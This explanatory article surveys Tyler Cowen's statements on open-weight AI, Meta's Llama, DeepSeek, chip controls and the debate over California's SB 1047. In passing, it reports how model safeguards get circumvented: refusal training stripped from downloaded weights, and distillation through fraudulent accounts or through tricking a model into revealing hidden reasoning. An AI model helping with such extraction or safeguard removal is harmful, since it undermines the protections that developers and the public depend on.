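# Tyler Cowen on open-source and open-weight AI models

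## Open weights, Llama and the record of Cowen's statements

Tyler Cowen is an American economist, blogger and columnist who writes often about artificial intelligence. He sometimes discusses open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, though usually in passing. Companies and governments disagree about whether developers should release their most capable models this way. Supporters expect more competition, lower prices and less dependence on a few firms. Critics object that criminals and hostile states can also use the models, and that a release cannot be undone. Cowen appears never to have written an essay on the question. His remarks are spread across blog posts, columns and interviews, some of which don't give his own opinion.

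### Weights, and what it means to release them

A language model converts text into numbers and runs them through a long series of multiplications and additions. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. Training adjusts these billions of weights until the output is good, and when training stops they hold whatever the model has learned. They are stored as a file, which The Spectator Australia described in June 2026 as "a very large set of numbers that can be copied perfectly and endlessly". In August 2026 the programmer Simon Willison (2026) ran a new 30-billion-parameter model from Meta on a laptop, using a version whose file was about 18 gigabytes.

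In *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, Nathan Lambert (2026) sorts models by what the developer releases. An open-weight model comes with trained weights that anyone can download and run. An open-source model, in the strict sense, also comes with its training data and code, so that outsiders can study or repeat the work. A closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT, stays on servers its developer controls, and users send it requests over the internet. Some models fall in between. Nvidia, for example, publishes much, but not all, of the data behind its Nemotron models.

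Mozilla, in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none described its training data as the Open Source Initiative's definition asks. Licences also add conditions. Willison (2026) approved of Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3, calling its restricted release "open weight" rather than "open source". Most people use the terms less carefully. Cowen generally uses "open-source" to mean models whose weights are public, whether or not their training data is disclosed.

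In practice, open and closed models differ in how much control the developer keeps after release. Every request to a closed model passes through the developer's machines, so the developer can log it, refuse it or cancel the account. In June 2026 Anthropic took its Fable 5 model offline for everyone after a US government order. The developer of an open-weight model can delete its own copy, fix the next version and sue people who break the licence, but copies that people have already downloaded keep working, so nobody can take the model offline for everyone.

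### Cowen's background and tie to Anthropic

Cowen holds a chair in economics at George Mason University and is faculty director of its Mercatus Center, according to the center's page *Tyler Cowen*. He writes the blog Marginal Revolution with his colleague Alex Tabarrok, hosts the interview podcast Conversations with Tyler, and was a columnist at Bloomberg before moving to The Free Press. He is an enthusiastic user of AI. In his latest book, he invites readers to let an AI assistant "entirely replace" reading it, according to Athenaeum Review's page *Tyler Cowen*.

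Cowen also advises Anthropic, which sells closed models. The company announced its Economic Advisory Council, with Cowen as a member, on 28 April 2025, as PYMNTS reported in *Anthropic Forms Council to Explore AI’s Economic Implications*. Another member, the economist Anton Korinek, told Hendrick (2025), in *UVA Darden Professor to Help Assess AI’s Economic Impact on New Council*, that the job involves giving research guidance and commenting on the company's assessments of its economic impact. That is different from deciding whether to publish weights, but readers of Cowen's columns still have reason to know about the role, and he disclosed it in June 2026 when he wrote about the Fable 5 order in The Free Press.

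Cowen's role as an adviser to Anthropic is relevant because the company has taken a side on open models. In the summer of 2026, hundreds of American companies signed a letter asking the US government to leave open models alone. M.G. Siegler reports in *Meta's Open Weight Whiplash* that Anthropic refused to sign, citing the security risks of open weights at the frontier. Cowen's remarks do not consistently favor Anthropic. He has called the spread of Chinese open models a loss for America, a view that suits Anthropic, but he has also cited open models as a reason not to fear concentrated power in AI, which suits Anthropic's competitors at least as well.

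### The dated record

A claim in Cowen's own words is worth more than a link, or a question to a guest, and the record has all of these in it. Apart from his remarks on DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose R1 model appeared in January 2025, the main entries are these:

- March 2023, own claim. Cowen opposed a petition for a six-month pause in AI development, as he recalled a year later on Marginal Revolution in *The death of the AI safety movement?* (2024). The petition concerned AI in general.
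- 30 January 2024, interviewer's question. Cowen asked the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen why open-source AI matters for national security.
- April 2024, excerpt without comment. In Marginal Revolution's *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill (from my email)* (2024), Cowen printed the policy writer Dean Ball's objections to the bill SB 1047, among them its likely effect on open models. He added no argument.
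- 2024, bare link. Cowen also linked to an article by Ball against the same bill, a fact that survives in Ball's reply to a critic, Hyperdimensional's *A Rebuttal to Zvi Mowshowitz*.
- May 2024, own claim. Cowen declared in Bloomberg that the AI safety movement had peaked, and called the hundreds of pending state bills the biggest obstacle to AI development.
- 24 July 2024, bare link. Cowen linked to Mark Zuckerberg's letter on open-source AI.
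- 15 March 2026, own claim. Cowen published *How to Lose the AI Arms Race*, a column on the temptation to slow AI development while America's enemies press on, to go by its summary on The Free Press' *Tyler Cowen* page.
- June 2026, own claim. In the Fable 5 column, Cowen predicted that many countries and companies would turn to open-source systems, "where there is no kill switch", and that the best of these would be Chinese. Cafe Hayek's *Some Links* (2026) reprinted the passage.
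- June 2026, own claim. Cowen warned on Marginal Revolution (2026) that a successful Mistral, the French AI developer, would gain leverage over France and its neighbours. He did not bring up open weights there, though Mistral has released several models that way.
- 15 July 2026, own claim inside a question. In Conversations with Tyler's *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite (Ep. 286)*, Cowen pointed to American corporations' use of open-source AI, often Chinese, and asked why anyone should worry so much about AI centralizing power.

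Nearly everything in the record before 2025 that mentions open models is someone else's argument. Cowen chose what to print and whom to question, and he mostly chose people who favour open models. That is decent evidence that he sympathises with their view, but weak evidence of how far his sympathy goes or what would change his mind.

### Llama, from a leak to a policy

In 2023 and 2024, American arguments about open weights were usually about Llama, Meta's family of models. Meta gave the first version to researchers in February 2023, and the weights soon leaked to the public.

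That April, after the leak, Google engineer Luke Sernau wrote in an internal document that Google was losing its edge, and that open models such as LLaMA were a bigger threat than OpenAI, according to Fortune (2023). He titled it "We have no moat", using Warren Buffett's word for an advantage that keeps competitors out. Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the text on 4 May in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, adding that they disagreed with it. The memo bears on whether a company can make money from a model when others give away something nearly as good. Cowen seems to have published nothing on the memo, but three years later he made a related point to Acemoglu, calling AI "an extraordinarily competitive market".

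On 18 July 2023 Meta deliberately released the next version, Llama 2, making it free for research and commercial use while Google and OpenAI kept their models confidential, as Fortune (2023) reported. Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, explained that a more open ecosystem "would unlock more progress". Llama 3 followed in April 2024, and Llama 3.1, whose largest version had 405 billion parameters, in July. Zuckerberg set out his full case for openness in a long public letter released with Llama 3.1.

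Part of Zuckerberg's case for open source was that it would serve the public good. In the passage that LWN reprinted, he wrote that it would give more people access to AI and keep power from concentrating in a few companies. He also argued that open models would be safer than the alternatives, and expected governments to eventually support them. Willison (2024) highlighted his boldest prediction, that Llama 3.1 would mark "an inflection point in the industry", after which most developers would mainly use open source.

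Zuckerberg's other reasons were commercial. In the extract that John Gruber (2024) posted, he explained that Meta did not want to depend on a competitor's closed system over the long term. To avoid that, Meta needed outsiders to build tools for Llama, make it cheaper to run and tune it for different chips. A Llama that only Meta used would do no better than the closed versions of the Unix operating system had done. Zuckerberg also expected AI to stay very competitive, so the lead from any one model would not last long.

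The business reasons are the more convincing half of the letter because they explain why a company would spend billions of dollars on a model and then give it away, a strategy that software analysts called risky, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. But those reasons could stop applying if a closed model ever served Meta better, and they would not oblige Meta to keep publishing weights.

In *Llama Llama-3-405B?*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who worries about catastrophic risk from AI, objected mainly to Meta's promise to keep releasing weights no matter what future models could do. He would have considered the release of Llama 3.1 good on balance if Zuckerberg had named a later point at which Meta would stop.

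The day after the release, Cowen (2024) posted *Mark Zuckerberg on open source AI*, a title and a link filed under "Web/Tech" with no comment. The link shows that Cowen thought the letter worth reading, but not that he accepted Zuckerberg's claim about safety, or even the one about competition.

The May 2024 Bloomberg column is the closest Cowen comes to an opinion on Llama in his own words, though it barely qualifies as one. He listed Meta with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as companies that had released major upgrades that spring, and welcomed the competition. He did not distinguish Meta, which had just published the weights of Llama 3, from the other three, which sold access to closed models.

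Zuckerberg's case faced a harder test on 1 November 2024, when Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some with links to the People's Liberation Army, had adapted a Llama model for military purposes. In the version of the story carried by Daily Maverick (2024), Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, called it the first substantial evidence of Chinese military experts systematically trying to exploit open models. The conditions of Meta's licence included a ban on military use and a requirement that services with more than 700 million users ask for permission, but a licence is hard to enforce against a foreign army. The researchers claimed that their system beat some models roughly 90% as capable as ChatGPT-4, but did not explain how they had measured performance or whether anyone was using the system.

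Michael McCaul, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, quickly responded by calling for the ENFORCE Act, which could in effect have barred American developers from releasing open weights, according to CNAS's *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race* (2024). Cowen appears to have stayed silent on this too. His record on Llama is limited to a link, a mention of Meta in a list, and one interview in which the guest made the arguments.

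### What Andreessen told Cowen

That interview took place at a conference held by Andreessen's venture capital firm, a16z, and Conversations with Tyler (2024) released it on 13 March. Cowen asked, "Why is open-source AI in particular important for national security?" The wording implies that it is important. But the format was rapid-fire and the guest was a well-known advocate, and interviewers in that position often phrase questions to get the guest's best case. It would be a mistake to quote the answer as Cowen's.

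Andreessen answered with an example from the history of computer security, transcribed in New Savanna's *Andreessen on Open Source AI* (2024). He rejected the view, held by one school of thought, that companies should hide their source code so that attackers can't find the flaws. The flaws remain in the hidden code, he argued, and anyone who obtains it has a complete index of them. He said it is easy to obtain, for instance by bribing the cleaners to put a USB stick into a machine at three in the morning. He thought it better to publish the code, write it to stay secure even when attackers can read it, and let many more people look for problems.

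The point about theft applies quite well to AI models. Weights are a file that can be stolen, so a government that relies on American companies keeping their weights secret is relying on those companies' security. The point about inspection is harder to apply. Programmers can read source code line by line and repair the flaws they find, but they can't read a list of 405 billion numbers that way, and most open-weight developers withhold the training data that might help explain it. Andreessen was also answering a question about flaws that let an attacker into a system, whereas the people who wanted to restrict Llama feared that someone would misuse a model that worked exactly as intended. Having more people inspect the weights does not do much to prevent such misuse.

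### Meta closes its models, then reopens some

Meta followed the letter's policy for one more generation of models. Zuckerberg had wanted Llama 4 to lead the field, including closed models. Its release on 5 April 2025 started poorly. Meta had entered a specially tuned version in a popular public ranking, and the site's operators said the company should have made this clearer. Meta previewed a much larger model, Behemoth, but never released it. By then developers had good open-weight alternatives from Google, Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba, and Willison thought Llama's restrictive licence had become a liability.

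Zuckerberg then brought in Alexandr Wang, the head of the data company Scale AI, and spent billions on new staff and data centres. The new team released its first model, Muse Spark, as a closed model in April 2026. As one would expect, the business argument for openness no longer held once Meta was behind and wanted to catch up.

Four months later Meta changed course again. On 10 August 2026 it released Muse Glimmer, the laptop-sized model that Willison tried, under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source software licence without Llama's special conditions. Zuckerberg published a 7,000-word essay on openness alongside it. Meta said it had never abandoned open models. Siegler found some truth in that and "also some gaslighting". He thought Meta had returned to open models because Chinese open-weight models had come close to the frontier at a fraction of the price, and American companies had begun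 to want them. Glimmer was well short of the frontier and weaker than Muse Spark 1.2, whose weights Meta promised to release later. Siegler expected Meta to sell its best models first and open them, or smaller relatives of them, afterwards, a much more modest policy than the one Zuckerberg announced in 2024.

Cowen made his plainest statements on open models, in the June 2026 column and the July conversation with Acemoglu, during the sixteen months between Llama 4 and Muse Glimmer. All but one of the key open-weight releases that Lambert lists for that period came from Chinese companies; the exception was OpenAI's gpt-oss. When Cowen finally spoke about open models in his own voice, he had mostly Chinese models in mind.

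## DeepSeek and the limits of containment

DeepSeek, which is backed by a Chinese hedge fund, released the open-weight models V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. Both came close to the best American models, even though the United States had banned sales of its most advanced chips to China. Cowen discussed the company several times over the next year or so. His argument, pieced together from these comments, is roughly that capable models spread whatever governments do, so containment can delay this but achieve little else. He mostly discusses chips and national leads, and treats open weights as one of several ways that a model's abilities spread.

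### What the chip controls bought

In *China’s DeepSeek Shows Why Trump’s Trade War Will Be Hard to Win*, a Bloomberg column of 9 January 2025, Cowen described trying DeepSeek's V3 for several days. This was before the release of R1 and the stock market panic. He called V3 fast, easy and free, and put it in the top tier, though below the best American models on difficult questions. DeepSeek had also reportedly trained it very cheaply, for $5.6 million by the company's own figure, according to RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025).

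Chip controls are supposed to weaken a country's AI models by denying it the advanced chips needed to train leading ones. But scarcity also gives engineers a reason to get more out of the chips they have. Cowen thought the controls had hampered China, with some benefit to American security, but had also sped up the development of good models that don't need the best chips. He added that somebody would almost certainly have found cheaper methods anyway. He left open whether the tradeoff was a good one, and paraphrased the economist Ludwig von Mises on the unintended consequences of government intervention.

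Cowen was also more worried in the column than in his later remarks. In the passage he posted on Marginal Revolution as *What should AI policy learn from DeepSeek?* (2025), he wrote that cheap training could put comparable systems within reach of Russia, Iran and Pakistan, or even of a foreign billionaire who could hire the staff. He wrote that such offshoots "could be more worrying yet" than the Chinese original. He did not mention open weights there, but they add to the concern because anyone building an offshoot can start from DeepSeek's own files.

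Others soon made the same point about incentives with less hesitation. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) suggested on 29 January that the controls might be accelerating Chinese progress. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued instead that the controls mattered even more than they had a week earlier, in an essay posted as *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*. His view deserves to be taken seriously because a technique that lets DeepSeek do more with a few chips also helps American companies that have many, so cheaper training doesn't close the gap by itself. Cowen's published excerpts don't address this argument.

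Events since then fit either view. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* estimates that the gap between the two countries' best models had shrunk from 12–14 months to 2–3 months by 2026, while Washington kept tightening the controls. But Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that the lag was "several months or more" and that Chinese labs were short of computing power, partly because of the controls. The shortage is large. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. The controls did not stop the American lead from shrinking, but they may have slowed China's progress. Nobody knows how quickly China would have caught up if it had been able to get all the chips it wanted.

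### What a ban on DeepSeek could reach

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, and within days it was a sensation. Cowen (2025), in *China’s Technology Is Now Cool Among American Youth*, told Bloomberg readers on 30 January that many young Americans found DeepSeek "downright cool". He thought they liked the flair and originality of Chinese products, and had not warmed to the Chinese Communist Party. Some of the forum comments in ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* suggest that DeepSeek had a more practical appeal because it was as good as the alternatives and cost less.

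Governments were already trying to keep DeepSeek out. Several American agencies and states barred their employees from using it on official devices, as did Canada, Australia and Taiwan, and Germany asked Apple and Google to drop the app. Most were worried about data, since DeepSeek stores users' input on servers in China. Blocking the app makes sense for that purpose, but it doesn't restrict the model itself. DeepSeek had published R1's weights, and Microsoft, Google and Amazon were soon offering the model from their own data centres, where it would have kept running even if DeepSeek's website had closed.

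In February, Cowen discussed DeepSeek on a Free Press podcast with Geoffrey Cain, who wrote a book on Chinese surveillance. Weiss introduced the episode, *Can America Win the AI War with China?*, as an inquiry into how America had been "caught flat-footed". Cowen called Cain more hawkish than himself. In his own summary, Marginal Revolution's *Can America Win the AI War with China?* (2025), Cowen argued that America might prefer China to do well with AI, because AI could upset China's political system more than America's. He also expected the two countries to end up working together against smaller troublemakers.

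The claim about China's political system goes back to a March 2023 Marginal Revolution post, *Yes, the Chinese Great Firewall will be collapsing*. Cowen predicted that language models would be so useful that Chinese people would seek out the best ones, which their government would not be censoring. He thought the pressure would grow once a good model could fit on a phone. This was the closest he came in those early years to arguing for open weights, because a phone that runs its own model doesn't need a foreign server that the authorities can block.

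So far, events have gone against the prediction. Chinese companies have built strong models of their own, so someone in Shanghai who wants a good model no longer has to look abroad. If AI does unsettle the Chinese system, it will have to be Chinese AI, and a 2023 law requires AI services in China to "uphold core socialist values".

### "Still thinks like an American"

By April 2025 Cowen was arguing that all the leading models have "souls rooted in the ideals of Western civilization". He wrote this in The Free Press, in a passage reprinted as Marginal Revolution's *Will American soft power triumph through AI?*. He meant that the models have Western habits of reasoning, including what counts as winning an argument or as a hard question, because developers train them mostly on Western books and websites. He thought this was also true of DeepSeek's model, because DeepSeek had used largely Western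 data and had very probably distilled the model from OpenAI's. Except on questions framed in explicitly anti-Communist terms, he wrote, "it still thinks like an American". He expected the thinking of Chinese companies, officials and the Party to drift in an American direction as they came to rely on such models.

The second of those routes is distillation, in which a developer sends a strong model a very large number of questions, records the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones, without having to steal any weights. The written reasoning behind an answer is especially useful because the weaker model can learn the method along with the result. According to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of tricking its models into revealing reasoning that OpenAI normally hides. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three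 Chinese labs, including DeepSeek, of using fraudulent accounts to draw more than 16 million exchanges from Claude, a campaign described in a memo from Fudan University.

These are accusations by competitors, though they make Cowen's "highly likely" a reasonable guess. He went further when he wrote that the Chinese "did not build their own model from scratch". Developers generally use distillation to improve a model they have already trained on ordinary text, so DeepSeek could have copied some of OpenAI's work and still done a great deal of its own. Cowen's argument about values doesn't depend on the copying, since Western training data alone would have much of the same effect.

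There is some evidence for the Western slant, at least in American models. *The 3 AI Problem* (2025) describes a study in which GPT answered the World Values Survey, a questionnaire that researchers use to compare countries. Its answers fell among those of English-speaking Protestant societies, and far from common opinion in Nigeria or the Philippines. Cowen would expect this result, but it doesn't show whether DeepSeek or Alibaba's Qwen would answer similarly.

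The evidence on Chinese models mostly concerns censorship. ChinaFile reports that researchers at the University of Southern California asked R1 more than 600 politically sensitive questions. The model left fewer than 2 percent unanswered. More often it gave evasive answers or official propaganda, and in over 11 percent of cases the reply did not match the question or the model's own reasoning. The China Media Project, a research group, got Qwen3 to list the points it would follow when asked about China's international reputation, which included avoiding negative or critical statements.

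Because the researchers picked questions that Beijing would dislike, the 11 percent figure is weak evidence of how R1 handles a tax form or a chemistry problem. But it weakens Cowen's exception, which he limited to questions framed against the Party. A question about China's reputation isn't framed against anyone, and the Southern California list included the economy and COVID-19. Yaqiu Wang of the University of Chicago told ChinaFile that political censorship also shapes the data a model learns from, so errors can appear in subjects unrelated to politics. Cowen could reply that none of this affects how a model argues or weighs evidence. That may be right, but it is hard to test, and he did not propose a way to do so.

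Open weights help Cowen's argument in one respect, because much of DeepSeek's censorship is applied by its app and website, and people who run the model themselves avoid that part. Some of the bias is in the weights and is harder to remove, though the American company Perplexity soon offered a version of R1 that it had retrained to remove the censorship. Foreigners are best placed to benefit. Users in China who rely on a domestic service still get censored answers, and they are the people whose thinking Cowen expected to change.

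Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google Brain and was later chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, takes nearly the opposite view of who gains the soft power. He told an audience of film-makers that a model's answer about Tiananmen Square reflects the values of the country that made it, Gardels reports in *China’s Open AI Models Are Advancing Its Global Soft Power*. Ng was also concerned that many African countries use DeepSeek and other Chinese models far more than American ones, because the more software people build on Chinese models, the less say America has in how the technology develops.

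Ng and Cowen could both be right, because a country can gain influence by supplying a technology even if that technology reflects someone else's ways of thinking. The Chinese government seems to believe it can gain influence this way. Premier Li Qiang promised in July 2025 that China would share its technology more openly, and an analyst at Georgetown University told ChinaFile that China was presenting itself as a "benevolent partner". Cowen's column deals only with what is inside the models, but by June 2026, when he regretted that countries would turn to Chinese open models, he evidently thought the supplier mattered too.

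### A window of two or three years

Cowen gave his fullest account of containment on 19 February 2026 to Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's former national security adviser, and Jon Finer, Sullivan's former deputy. Both had practised containment through their work on the chip controls. In *AI With a Western Soul (with Tyler Cowen)*, Sullivan and Finer (2026) asked him how much it matters who leads in AI.

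Cowen thought that leads in AI don't last. He gave a 10 percent chance that China would reject AI as too subversive. Otherwise he expected it to stay about a year behind in models but ahead in energy, which might make up for the difference. Chinese developers "distill from our models", he said, and it is "hard to keep a big edge in this area". He noted that no American company had got far ahead of the others either. He also said that people expected good things of the next DeepSeek model. DeepSeek published the weights of V4 Pro that April and of a smaller V4 model in July, according to Willison, but in August it offered an updated V4 Pro only through its own service, at least at first.

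Sullivan asked Cowen about the theory, which Sullivan himself doubts, that the first country past some threshold in AI would gain a decisive advantage. Cowen compared it to the atom bomb, which only America had for a few years. He said a big lead in AI might make Washington confident for two or three years that it could defend Taiwan, but then China would catch up and the two would be back where they started "at a higher level of destructiveness". He doubted that America could use those years to sabotage Chinese training and keep its lead. "Good luck with that," he said, because China could disconnect the relevant systems from global networks.

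This depends heavily on his view that AI research will always be "a bit of a messy slog", with people steering it. Anthropic, the company he advises, places more value on a lead. It argues that America and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by closing loopholes in the chip controls and stopping distillation, and that this would be "enormously advantageous" by 2028 because AI increasingly helps to train new AI. CNAS (2026) is similarly concerned that every American model Chinese developers distil gives them gains they can keep, just as AI may be about to speed up research.

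Cowen and Anthropic disagree about what would happen while America held a lead over China in AI. If progress is steady, a one-year lead gives the leader only a year's worth of extra ability. If the leader's models make its research several times faster, it could gain far more than that before the other side catches up. Cowen rejected the idea that AI will rapidly improve itself without human help, but Anthropic's case requires only a partial speed-up. Anthropic also thinks a lead would help in talks with Chinese experts about safety. Using a lead this way doesn't require America to attack anyone, so Cowen's examples of wars that America declined to start have little bearing on it.

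Despite these limits, Cowen told Sullivan and Finer that he would not remove the chip controls, which he had favoured from the start. He said that their value was bound to decay and that dropping them might not be "the end of the world", but that "limited gains are better than no gains". The Trump administration had already decided in December 2025 to license sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, a move that Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026), unlike Cowen, defended on the grounds that AI progress had levelled off.

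### If a delay justifies chip controls, why not closed weights?

That last sentence could also be used to argue against open weights. Suppose an American company has a model six months ahead of anything in China. If it publishes the weights, Chinese developers have the model the same day and can distil it as much as they like, without an account that could be suspended. If it withholds them, those developers must do the work themselves or distil the model through a service whose operator might catch them. Withholding the weights would delay them by only a few months. Cowen does not appear to have addressed this comparison, so what follows is analysis, except where it cites him.

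Restrictions on chips are easier to enforce than restrictions on model weights. Chips are physical objects from a small number of factories, and although smugglers get some through, a government can stop many of them. A file of weights costs almost nothing to copy. According to the Cato Institute's *Tyler Cowen explains why banning Chinese open-source AI models is impossible*, Cowen used this argument in July 2026 against a proposed ban on Chinese open models. But he was talking about files that were already widely available online. An unreleased American model is on one company's servers, and the US government would have only a handful of such companies to watch. So although the difficulty of enforcement is a strong reason not to try to recall a released model, it is only a weak reason to release one.

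Distillation reduces what withholding a model's weights can achieve. In *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* (as cited in Willison, 2026), the technology analyst Ben Thompson considers distillation nearly impossible to stop, since it only involves asking a model questions. He proposes that American law forbid terms of service that ban it. If he is right, others can copy some of a closed model's abilities anyway, though more slowly than if its weights were published.

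The harm to American users gives Cowen a stronger argument. Chip controls reduce American chipmakers' sales, but American AI companies can still buy the chips. Withholding weights directly harms Americans who would have used them, including start-ups that can't afford to train their own models. Cowen has made a similar argument that banning Chinese models would hurt American companies that already depend on them, according to the summary of TBPN's *Tyler Cowen Doesn't Think America Should Ban Chinese AI Models* (2026). The same concern for domestic users would favour American releases.

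Chinese developers would gain little from the weights of an American model no better than DeepSeek's latest, but publishing the weights of one that is a year ahead would give away most of that lead. Cowen's reasoning about chips therefore seems to support withholding the weights of only the very best American models for a while and releasing the rest.

Cowen also raised second-order effects in his first DeepSeek column. Washington has already tried to control exports of models as it does chips. Biden's rule of January 2025 would have required licences to export leading closed models to most of the world, as From the New World's *The Case for Undoing Biden’s AI Diffusion* explains, and the order that took Fable 5 offline in June 2026 was also an export control. Ng told his audience that the Fable order had led many governments to look for open-weight models that nobody could take away, a response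 Cowen had predicted. Chip controls also push China to make its own chips, but CEPA's *America’s AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute* estimates that they still give American companies a few extra years. By contrast, a foreign company that loses access to an American model can download a Chinese one the same day.

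## Misuse and proliferation: the case for restriction and Cowen's replies

The case for restricting the most capable open models rests mainly on what criminals and terrorists could do with them. A developer that publishes weights can never take them back. People who run an open model privately can remove its safeguards, the training and filters meant to make it refuse dangerous requests. An attacker can also operate with "zero visibility to any provider or defender", as Travis Lanham of the security company Armadin says in Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).

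Cyberattacks and biological weapons cause the most concern, because a model that gave real help with either would give it to everyone who downloaded it. *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law* (Weil, 2024) argues that developers should have to limit access to a model unless they are confident it couldn't do enormous damage in the wrong hands.

Few people go further and ask for a general ban. The blogger Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* that he knows of no AI safety organisation that makes opposing open weights central to its work. A more common position is that developers should test every model and publish the weights only of those that pass. Anthropic has come close to this by supporting open models "that don't have dangerous capabilities", though Alexander adds that the industry expects open models to be dangerously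 good at hacking within a year. Testing also has to cover more when the weights will be public, because others might modify the model and nobody can withdraw the weights if the testers miss something.

### "No ongoing stasis"

In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, first posted on Marginal Revolution as "Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history", Cowen (2023) argued that Americans had lived through decades without radical technological change, and that this period was ending whatever they did about AI. He saw no prospect of an international agreement, since governments couldn't even revive the World Trade Organization. He also thought nobody could predict the long-term effects of such a technology, just as people in Gutenberg's day couldn't predict those of printing, and recommended "radical agnosticism" about specific forecasts of disaster.

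The essay is about AI development as a whole, so it applies to open weights only by inference. The inference is that a society too decentralised to halt AI will also struggle to stop it from spreading.

A critic on the LessWrong page *Response to Tyler Cowen* replied that people can know a technology's immediate dangers without knowing its long-term effects. Engineers can say that a particular reactor design might melt down without forecasting the future of nuclear power. Whether a particular model would help a novice make a pathogen is a similar question. Uncertainty about long-term effects also doesn't clearly favour publishing a model's weights. If nobody can foresee what people will do with a model, a developer has some reason to sell access first, because it can still publish the weights later.

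Cowen's concern for liberty gives him a better argument. According to the episode description he reposted in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (Cowen, 2023), he says the worriers are too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state over an uncertain risk. A government that wanted to stop people using weights already in circulation would have to police what they run on their own computers. But a rule for the few companies that train frontier models would be much less intrusive.

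### Safety by trial and error

Cowen's May 2024 Bloomberg column, which Financial Advisor ran in full as *The AI Safety Movement Is Dead* (2024), explains how he expects AI to become safe. He wrote that complete safety in advance was never realistic. People had dealt with the problems of printing and computers case by case, he argued, and the best course with AI was to "forge ahead", offer systems to users and improve them along the way. As evidence that disaster was not close, he noted that stock markets were at record highs and that top scientists were not publishing models of it in Science or Nature. He expected safety work to continue, but wrote on Marginal Revolution that "AI safetyism" had peaked as an intellectual movement.

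The market evidence is more relevant to the risk of the world ending than to misuse, because a cyberattack could do billions of dollars of damage and barely move a stock index. The argument from trial and error is stronger, but it fits closed models best, since their developers can see how people misuse them and correct the version everyone is using. Cowen wrote of offering "services" to users and did not say whether this included published weights.

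He also complained about California's SB 1047, which, he wrote, would require "pre-approval for advanced systems". The bill's likely effect on open models was one of the main points in dispute.

### SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024. According to Hyperdimensional's *California's Effort to Strangle AI*, the bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and any that performed about as well. Developers had to consider whether such a model would make it significantly easier to cause mass casualties, for example with a biological weapon, or to do $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They could certify for themselves that it would not, so the term "pre-approval" was imprecise.

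Open models had a particular problem because the developer had to account for "posttraining modifications", which for an open model could include anything anyone did to the weights. A developer that couldn't rule out the danger had to be able to shut the model down and prevent people from using it, or any model derived from it, to cause critical harm, but no developer can guarantee this after releasing the weights.

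Dean Ball, who wrote the Hyperdimensional article, made this objection in an email that Cowen published without comment on Marginal Revolution as *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill*. Ball argued that the pressure to monitor users and cut off their access could make it "nearly impossible" to open-source frontier models. He also asked whether Steve Jobs and Steve Wozniak would have founded Apple if they had risked jail over what criminals did with their computers.

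In a passage that Ball quoted on Hyperdimensional, Zvi Mowshowitz replied that the bill would not ban any existing open model. Alexander summarised the rest of Mowshowitz's defence in Astral Codex Ten's *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill*. The shutdown requirement applied only to copies in the developer's possession, as Wiener's office confirmed. Once a model had passed its tests, the developer could publish it and outsiders could retrain it without testing it again. Developers risked perjury only if they lied deliberately. Alexander guessed that the testing would add less than 1 percent to the cost of training a model on the scale of GPT-5.

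The supporters were more convincing about the bill's immediate effects, and Ball was more convincing about its later ones. Ball correctly expected open models to match GPT-4 before long. Alexander himself accepted that once models could help build weapons of mass destruction, companies would be unable to publish them, because anyone could undo the safety training. His reaction was "Sounds . . . good?" Weil also thought the bill might substantially inhibit open-source development, and considered that an acceptable tradeoff. He also wanted developers to face strict liability, meaning they would pay for harm their models caused even if they had taken every reasonable precaution.

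So both sides expected the law to keep a provably dangerous model closed. They disagreed about how soon such models would exist and whether developers could ever prove that a harmless model was harmless. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it regulated models by their size and cost when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

### Why terrorist attacks are rare

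Cowen's most direct reply on misuse came in a podcast discussion that he excerpted the next month in *Metascience podcast on science and safety* (Cowen, 2024). He wondered why there are so few terrorist attacks when simple ones would be easy to carry out. His best guess was that bad management, rather than a lack of science, holds terrorists back. If he is right, a model that explains biology wouldn't remove their main obstacle.

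Several sources support this. Most terrorist groups innovate very little, according to CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, because failed experiments are costly and guns, bombs and vehicles already work. Alexander checked Wikipedia's list of bioterrorism incidents and found that the median non-state incident killed no one. Second Thoughts' *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* reports that biosecurity practitioners focus on what makes bioweapons rare, such as access to facilities, while AI researchers focus on how models might help build them. The practitioners do accept that AI lowers some barriers.

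But AI can help with management too. Cowen joked that it would be weird if the greatest risk of GPT models was that they gave terrorists basic management tips. That seems less weird now that AI agents can plan and carry out thousands of steps on their own. Expert opinion on biological risk also shifted soon after he posted the excerpt. *How to Solve AI Biosecurity* contrasts a December 2024 review, which found no immediate risk from language models, with OpenAI's warning the following April that its models were approaching the level it called high risk. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* describes a remaining obstacle, the need for specialised biological software to design a dangerous new organism. One researcher quoted there expects AI agents to be running such software within a few years.

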